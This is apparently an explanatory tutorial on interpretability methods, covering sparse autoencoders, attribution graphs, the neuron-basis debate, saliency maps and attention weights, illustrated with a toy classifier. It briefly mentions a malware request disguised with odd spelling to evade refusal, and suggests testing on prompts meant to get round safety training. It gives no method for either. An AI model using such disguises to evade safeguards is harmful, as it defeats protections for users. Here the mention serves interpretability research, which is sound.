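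An autoencoder for the model with two units could have three features, whose directions are the three rows of the table. On a review about music it returns f = (0, 1, 0) and reconstructs the activations perfectly. The features are monosemantic (each has one meaning), although both units respond to several topics. But the autoencoder can't undo the interference completely. On a review about acting and music it returns f = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its reconstruction is half the right size, with a squared error of 0.25.

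He and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on three Qwen3 models. They replaced the sum in the loss with a penalty on the number of active features, and used an activation function that sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. For the smallest model, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time. Allowing more active features barely changed how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. Evidently, a reconstruction can be numerically close and still lose something the model uses.

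Replacing units with features also doesn't settle how finely to divide up the concepts, because researchers choose m, the number of features. With a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features seemed to promote that word. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover, leaving the general one with something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

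### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic link features into an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation that leads from one prompt to one output. A list of features alone doesn't show this computation.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the residual stream at each layer and learns to predict the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. Its features can replace the MLP blocks, which gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

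A model that agrees half the time is not good enough for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt they add error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position takes from the others) and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. After this, features affect one another only through weighted sums. The edge from feature s to feature t is

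A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight connecting them. The edges coming into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. In the toy classifier's graph for "not bad", both words would have an edge of 1 into h, the constant would supply −1, and h would have an edge of 4 into the score.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, so a program prunes them, typically removing nine in ten nodes while keeping about 80% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the result by raising or lowering feature activations in the original model.

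One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and then to a "say DAG" feature. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

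That limitation can be severe. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, and it correctly chose option B. Their graph traces the answer to an active feature for tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year, because the attention patterns had already selected the option. They report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

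Error terms can also hide where a behaviour comes from. For a request to write malware, disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the source of the refusal could not be traced. The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can affect the output. The toy classifier's graph for "bad" would not contain h, even though the label is negative only because h is inactive.

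Most fundamentally, a replacement model can produce the right activations by a different mechanism. Tests on the original model guard against this, but Ameisen and colleagues call them very coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

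They also mention that one could build the same kind of graph from MLP units without a transcoder, and that units become more interpretable as their activations get stronger. The researchers who returned to units in 2026 built on both ideas.

### The return to units

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a behaviour. They used the agreement task familiar from Lakretz and colleagues, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated each unit's influence from gradients, kept the most influential units, and set all the others to their average activation. Then they computed

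faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. The subscripts stand for the model with only the chosen units running normally, with none of them, and with all of them. A value of 1 means that the chosen units reproduce the whole preference. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the chosen units to check that the preference disappears.

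About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP units were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests. Sets of sparse-autoencoder features had to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons measured the output of the MLP block, where the contributions of all the units are added together. Measuring the units before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

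Agreement is a narrow task, so Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential units and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. Selecting units by hand also makes the account simpler than the model's actual computation. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

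Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the superposition argument and contends that the cat-and-car unit was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its units covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. This is evidence against the idea that a network short of units starts combining unrelated things in one unit, at least in this family of image models.

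From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a unit's activation, which in many current models can be strong in both directions. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as a unit's response spreading to related inputs. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

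The essay drew enthusiasm and scepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

A month later, the same company published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks (experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This means that a unit has most of its influence when it fires strongly, so a description of its strong firings covers most of what it does. Different units are weak on different tokens,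 so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the units are useless.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on units and describe them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the unit fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is seldom related to the unit's topic. Our negation description of h would also do well against random reviews and fail only on ones like "not great". Two of their other tests are harder. In one, they ablated a unit and put back activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In the other, the agents used descriptions to write texts that made units fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

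Accepting all this doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP units. All the layers share the stream, so it has much more to hold in limited space. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If Linsefors is right, the superposition argument fails at its third step, because a network can hold more concepts than units without using its units as shared storage.

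### What counts as one meaning

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. We built the model of film topics to have superposition. It stores three topics in two units, and neither unit has one meaning. But if we count poles, three of the four have a single meaning: the positive side of A means acting, the positive side of B means music, and the negative side of B means plot. Only the negative side of A is mixed. Cammarata's 90% is therefore compatible with more sharing than it may seem to allow.

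The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. A unit that fires strongly on the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one topic or three. Cammarata says the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight, and that early readers had felt lost without a number. Among strong activations in the sets examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

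It matters even more whether we define a unit's meaning by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the unit is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention that name.

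The toy classifier's unit h is similar. It fires on "not bad", which is praise, and on "bad, and not even short", which is a complaint, and both times it adds 4 points towards a positive label. Knowing that h adds 4 points is enough to predict the effect of ablating it, but predicting when the classifier will go wrong also requires knowing that h fires on both praise and complaints.

Shone and Dunlap find that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a strong result, but it doesn't contradict the older finding that units fire on unrelated inputs. Their definition makes a low figure more likely, because a unit's output vector is fixed while its inputs can vary without limit. They read the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*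 that the J-lens averages gradients over many positions in text, some of which are very noisy, and that they have since built a version that filters out much of the noise.

A fixed vector can still contain several concepts. ROTATE (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a unit's weights into "vocabulary channels" without running the model on any text. It projects the weights onto the model's vocabulary and searches for directions in which a few words stand out sharply from the rest. The method starts from the premise that units with one coherent concept already have this property. If other units need splitting first, a single unit may be too coarse a piece to interpret, even when we judge it by its output.

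### What more experiments could settle

Other parts of the dispute are factual. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, counting how many units each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of units needed rose in every family.

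| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers show how much there would be to read, not whether each unit has one meaning. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 units because they were explaining the choice between two verb forms, whereas inneratom-ai tried to preserve all of a model's predictions. Even if every unit had a perfect one-line description, a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take 286,000 lines.

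The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts chosen by the router, and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active units instead of 7.8%, so the model is still sparse, but less so. If one ranks all the units together, the best 12% are enough.

The router may also make units look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, units in the experts seemed to fire on few distinct tokens, but mainly because the router had already sent them similar ones. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the units looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

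The choice of text greatly affected what BERT's units seemed to mean. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results come from, and argues that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in new situations, not by how well it explains familiar ones. The post suggests trying nonsense text, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes judging an explanation of the model's internals by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

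## Which input words mattered

Someone who asks why a model rejected a particular text usually wants to know which words made the difference. A saliency map scores each input word by how much it mattered to one prediction, often displaying the scores as a heat map over the text. The heat maps in the earlier sections coloured words by the value of a single unit, whereas a saliency map colours them by their effect on the output.

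"Mattered" can mean several things, though. Two methods can give the same word different scores without either having made a mistake.

### Three ways to score a word

The most direct way is to remove the word and run the model again. If f(x) is the output we want to explain, such as the toy classifier's score z, the leave-one-out score of word i is

s_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing one word at a time and measuring how the output changes needs only black-box access and one extra run per word. But the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word was important. And if two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, which makes both look unimportant.

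A cheaper way is to multiply the word's embedding e_i by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding, number by number, and add up the results:

s_i = g_i · e_i

Here g_i is the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives every word's score. If the model were only a weighted sum, each score would be exactly what that word adds to the output. Some researchers leave out the embedding and use the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm), which measures how sensitive the output is to the word but not whether the word raises or lowers it.

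Gradients can miss an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

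s_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + α(e − b)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, as it should. In general the scores satisfy a requirement called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output:

Σ s_i = f(x) − f(b)

A program can't compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise users to check that it does.

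Integrated gradients requires a baseline input, which is awkward to choose for text. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends setting all the embeddings to zero, although this does not correspond to any word. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance.

### Two answers for "not bad"

In the toy classifier, a word's embedding is simply its 1 or 0, and the baseline is the empty review, which scores 0.

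| Method | not | bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times embedding | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving out "not" lowers the score from 1 to −2, a drop of 3, and leaving out "bad" lowers it to −1, a drop of 2. The gradients are also 3 for "not" (−1 + 4) and 2 for "bad", as before. The two words' scores add up to 5, although the review's score is only 1, because each word gets full credit for the 4 points that require both.

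Integrated gradients averages each word's gradient as both inputs increase together from 0 to 1. Until the inputs reach one half, h is zero and the gradients are −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad". After that, they are 3 and 2. The averages are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which add up to the score.

Both figures for "bad", 2 and 0, are correct. The 2 describes what happens close to this review, if we weaken or remove "bad" and leave "not" in place. The 0 describes the whole path from the empty review, on which "bad" first lowers the score and then raises it by the same amount. Deleting "bad" turns the label negative, so the 0 does not mean that the model ignores the word. The 3 and the 2 are also not shares of the score.

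Another, less obvious problem with gradients is that two classifiers no user could tell apart can have different maps. Suppose we replace the unit h with max(0, 2·not + bad − 2). It still equals 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the new classifier gives the same score as the old one on all sixteen reviews. But the gradients for "not bad" are now 7 and 2, and integrated gradients gives about 1.67 and −0.67. The leave-one-out scores don't change. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give identical scores to two networks with identical outputs. Integrated gradients does, but only if the outputs also agree at points between words, which no user can type.

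### LIME and Shapley values

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a given input. For text, it makes many copies with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The fitted weights are the word scores. "Not bad" has only four versions, including the empty one. If all four count equally, the fit gives 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad", like integrated gradients. If we ignore the empty version as too distant, it gives 3 and 2, like leave-one-out. The scores therefore depend on how the user defines "near". On longer texts they also depend on the random choice of copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook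 such sources of uncertainty. LIME can still expose real faults. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 92.4% accuracy, but LIME's explanations revealed that it depended on a quirk of the dataset.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. In "not bad", "not" changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its value is 1. "Bad" changes the score by −2 or 2, so its value is 0. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) called these scores SHAP values and placed six existing methods, including LIME, in one family. *Robustness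 and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that Shapley values are the only scores in that family with three properties. They add up to the output, they give absent features zero, and they are consistent, which roughly means that a word's score never falls when a change to the model makes the word contribute more. But a text of 20 words has about a million subsets, so programs have to estimate the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists weighted regression, random sampling and shortcuts for particular types of model.

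Shapley values and integrated gradients each have a proof of uniqueness, so such a proof doesn't settle which method is best. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The two methods agree on "not bad" but not in general. For min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

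### The first maps for text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted saliency maps from computer vision to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM (which also reads the text backwards) to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They then plotted the absolute value of the gradient for each number in each word's embedding.

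On "I hate the movie", the maps of all three networks highlighted "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM's map gave almost no weight to any other word. The simple network's map was misleading for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". It emphasised only the second clause, although the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues tested "though the plot is interesting" by itself, the network classified it as positive with high confidence, so it must have relied on the first clause to classify the full sentence. They concluded that gradients may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear models.

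Their findings on negation and intensifiers came from plots of the network's activations, not from the saliency maps. Phrases such as "a lot" and "incredibly" strengthened a few of the activations. Both "not good" and "not bad" appeared among the negative words, which suggests that the network had not simply learned to reverse whatever follows "not". A saliency map would be a poor way to discover this, because it scores "not" and "bad" separately and doesn't score the combination.

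### Planting a known answer

Li and colleagues could catch the misleading map because the sentence was simple, but usually nobody knows the right scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four maps of one BERT prediction about a film review. Gradient length gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, LIME and gradient times embedding give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model's predictions depended on famous names couldn't tell from these maps whether they did.

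So they built models for which they knew which words mattered. They inserted made-up words into copies of some training texts and set the labels of these copies by a rule. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second made-up word was also present. In a third, the label depended on which of two words came first. These models scored close to 100% on new texts containing the planted words, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Since nothing else in the new texts could predict the label, the models must have been using the planted words, and a faithful map should rank those words at the top.

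The table shows what percentage of the planted words each method put there, for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient times embedding | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
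| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

The crudest method worked best on BERT but found only about half of the two-word shortcuts on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past its layers unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's token for a masked word improved the results of integrated gradients, but they were still worse than those of the crudest method.

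Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the vector's length cut the result on single words from 99% to about 41%, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used averages in a similar experiment and recovered only 12% to 13% of planted words, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. Explaining the probability instead of the score made a noticeable difference only to integrated gradients. This makes sense for a model with two labels, because switching to the probability multiplies every word's gradient at a given input by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Integrated gradients combines gradients from a path of inputs, and the factor changes along that path, so its ranking can change.

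*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, values this test because it establishes what the model relies on, which human opinions about the important words can't do. But planted words are unusually clear cues, so a method that finds them may do worse on ordinary text, where evidence is spread over many words. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

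### Masking words and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tested maps on unmodified datasets instead. They reasoned that if a method finds the words that matter, masking those words should reduce the model's performance more than masking random ones. They retrained the model after masking, because a model that has never seen masked text might fail on it for that reason alone.

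Redundancy complicates this. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model retrained without "great" can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so a perfectly good map would look useless. They therefore mask the top 10% of words, retrain, compute a new map, and repeat with the next 10%. The second map should pick up "liked". On an artificial problem with four interchangeable features, this procedure matched the ideal order of removal, but computing the map only once did not.

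They summarise each result as a percentage. Zero means the method did no better than random masking, and 100% means performance dropped immediately to the level with everything masked. They tested an LSTM and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) on eight datasets. The table gives three results for RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
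| IMDB (film reviews) | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories with questions) | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method performed best on every dataset. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient and was sometimes worse than random, although the bAbI-3 figure is very uncertain. Performance usually dropped most over the first 10% or 20% of words, so the top of a ranking seems more trustworthy than the rest. Attention weights, which the next section discusses, were competitive on most datasets.

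One flaw in the test can give a good method a low score. The maps explain the correct label, so the test removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak of label information can only lower a method's score.

Retraining also means the test evaluates a type of model on a task rather than the particular model somebody wants to explain. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked texts in the original fine-tuning, so masked inputs resemble the training data and the test needs no retraining.

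Different methods did best in the two kinds of test. Gradient length was clearly the best for BERT on planted words, but integrated gradients did better for RoBERTa on real film reviews. These results may be compatible, since the models and details differ, and finding one decisive word is a different job from ranking many weak clues. Both groups conclude that the best method depends on the model and the task. A developer would therefore have to test the methods on their own model before trusting any of them.

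### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but did not expect the numbers to match.

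Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures and applied them to six methods on an LSTM that sorted news by topic. They compared the 11 top-ranked words, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position in both lists. This standard is strict because moving one word to the top shifts all the others. Agreement was higher when they counted shared words in any order, for example 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input.

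In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Attribution methods also disagree when applied to large language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared how LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same sets of explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, though their top three overlapped by about 60%. The researchers also trained models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers, as measured by one of these methods, but the improvement mostly did not appear when they used another.

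Maps can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the "not bad" example shows. Agreement can also be misleading. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients both rank "not" above "bad", so their rankings are identical, although one gives "bad" 2 points and the other gives it none.

### When every output token has its own map

Unlike a classifier, a generative model produces a new output with every token, and each output can have its own map of which input words mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues made these maps for an English-to-German translation and found that "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" mostly on "morning".

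Li and colleagues had already found that when a network repeating its input sentence wrote "boring", the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", had more influence than the "boring" in the input. This complicates the question of which input words mattered, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution map has no fixed meaning until we specify what it explains and which tokens can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all preceding tokens can receive credit, the map shows that "noir" depends heavily on "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, the map highlights "black".

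Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model answering 120 factual questions. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. The rest went to tokens that mark up the conversation. When Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive attribution, nearly half of the prompt's five top-ranked tokens changed.

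Misreading such a map can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. The map only identifies what helped to predict the next word. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the map for the invented word highlights the words just before it. A passage in the document may still have misled the model, but a developer who concludes that the document played no part might adjust how the model generates text. To check whether the document misled the model, the developer needs a map restricted to the document.

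That restriction also leaves out the prompt's indirect influence through tokens the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this influence. Their graphs connect tokens, unlike those of Ameisen and colleagues, which connect features inside the network. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and writes "Texas" and then "Austin". Suppose also that "Texas" depends entirely on "Dallas", while "Austin" depends 70% on "Texas" and 30% on "capital". The usual method discards the 70% because "Texas" is not in the prompt, so "Dallas" gets no credit for "Austin". Walker and Ewetz pass the 70% back through "Texas" to "Dallas", which gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, while "capital" gets 0.3.

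For longer texts they put all the direct influences into a table A and add up the effects along every path:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and Y contains the total influence of each token on each later one. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this method improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. Walker and Ewetz set all negative influences to zero to keep the sums stable, so a word that counted against the output does not appear on the map. They present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as the model's actual computation.

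Large models can also break the completeness guarantee that made integrated gradients attractive. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send a token to different experts as the input moves away from the baseline, which makes the output jump in ways that gradients don't capture. Nguyen found that with 200 steps the scores typically missed the correct total by 47%, and that more steps didn't reliably help. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the error to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in the order of their scores did more damage than deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs. Completeness doesn't guarantee useful scores either. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that complete, linear methods can do no better than chance at some tasks, such as spotting spurious features.

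Some researchers think generative models need new methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that noise in gradients can build up from token to token, and that removing words can make a text incoherent. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object to treating the model as approximately linear. They add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and report that their maps are more faithful than those from existing methods across several models.

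In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of why a model wrote a wrong token instead of a right one. They locate the first token where an answer goes wrong and look for a replacement that would have led the model back towards a correct answer. Then they divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input tokens, which removes anything that favoured both equally. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks, but found a clear pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Even among these, the attribution maps were informative for only some failures.

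## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Making a saliency map requires choosing a method and doing extra computation, but many language models already compute attention weights, which look similar. An attention mechanism gives each position in a text a weight. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, researchers commonly read them as shares of importance for about five years before several groups tested that reading in 2019.

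### A weighted average of positions

Suppose a network has turned the words of a text into vectors h₁, h₂ and so on. Attention computes a score e_j for each vector, converts the scores into weights α_j, and passes on the weighted average c:

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

c = Σ_j α_j h_j

The network learns how to compute the scores during training. In a transformer, each position has a query, a key and a value vector. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each of these vectors. The value vectors take the place of h. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in components called attention heads.

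For a three-word example, we can change the toy classifier to take an attention-weighted average of its words' values instead of adding them up. "Great" keeps its value of 2, "Oscar" keeps its value of 1, and every other word has a value of 0. The label is positive if the average, c, is above 0.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Oscar | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
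| film | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The output is 0.24 × 2 + 0.67 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 1.15, so the label is positive. A heat map of the weights would suggest that "Oscar" is the main reason.

Such pictures became popular through machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, which worked badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word and computed new weights for these vectors for each word of the translation. For models trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8.

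"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" shows the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and lighter squares for higher weights. Most of the light squares lie along the diagonal, since the two languages have similar word order. But when the network translated "European Economic Area", it skipped ahead to put weight on "Area" for "zone", then moved back one word at a time for the two adjectives. For the "l'" in "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

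Attention weights seemed to explain a prediction without extra work, because the network needed them anyway. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that grids of these weights show which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. They also mentioned that each source vector summarises the whole sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words, a detail that turned out to be very important.

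The reasoning behind the heat maps goes roughly like this:

1. The weights decide how much of each position the model passes on.
2. What the model passes on determines the output.
3. So the positions with high weights are the reasons for the output.

Both premises are true of the three-word example, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If we delete "Oscar", the word with the highest weight, and recompute the weights, the output rises from 1.15 to 1.46 because the average now gives "great" more weight. Deleting "great" instead lowers the output to 0.88. The output would also stay at 1.15 if we put a weight of 0.575 on "great", 0.425 on "film" and zero on "Oscar".

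### Testing the weights in recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for both problems in trained models. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs followed by a single attention layer, and the tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They first compared the attention weights with gradient scores and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings of the words are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives some of the averages, including those for a simpler model without a recurrent network, in which each position represents only its own word.

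| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, negative reviews | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Diabetes in hospital records, positive cases | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial stories with questions) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

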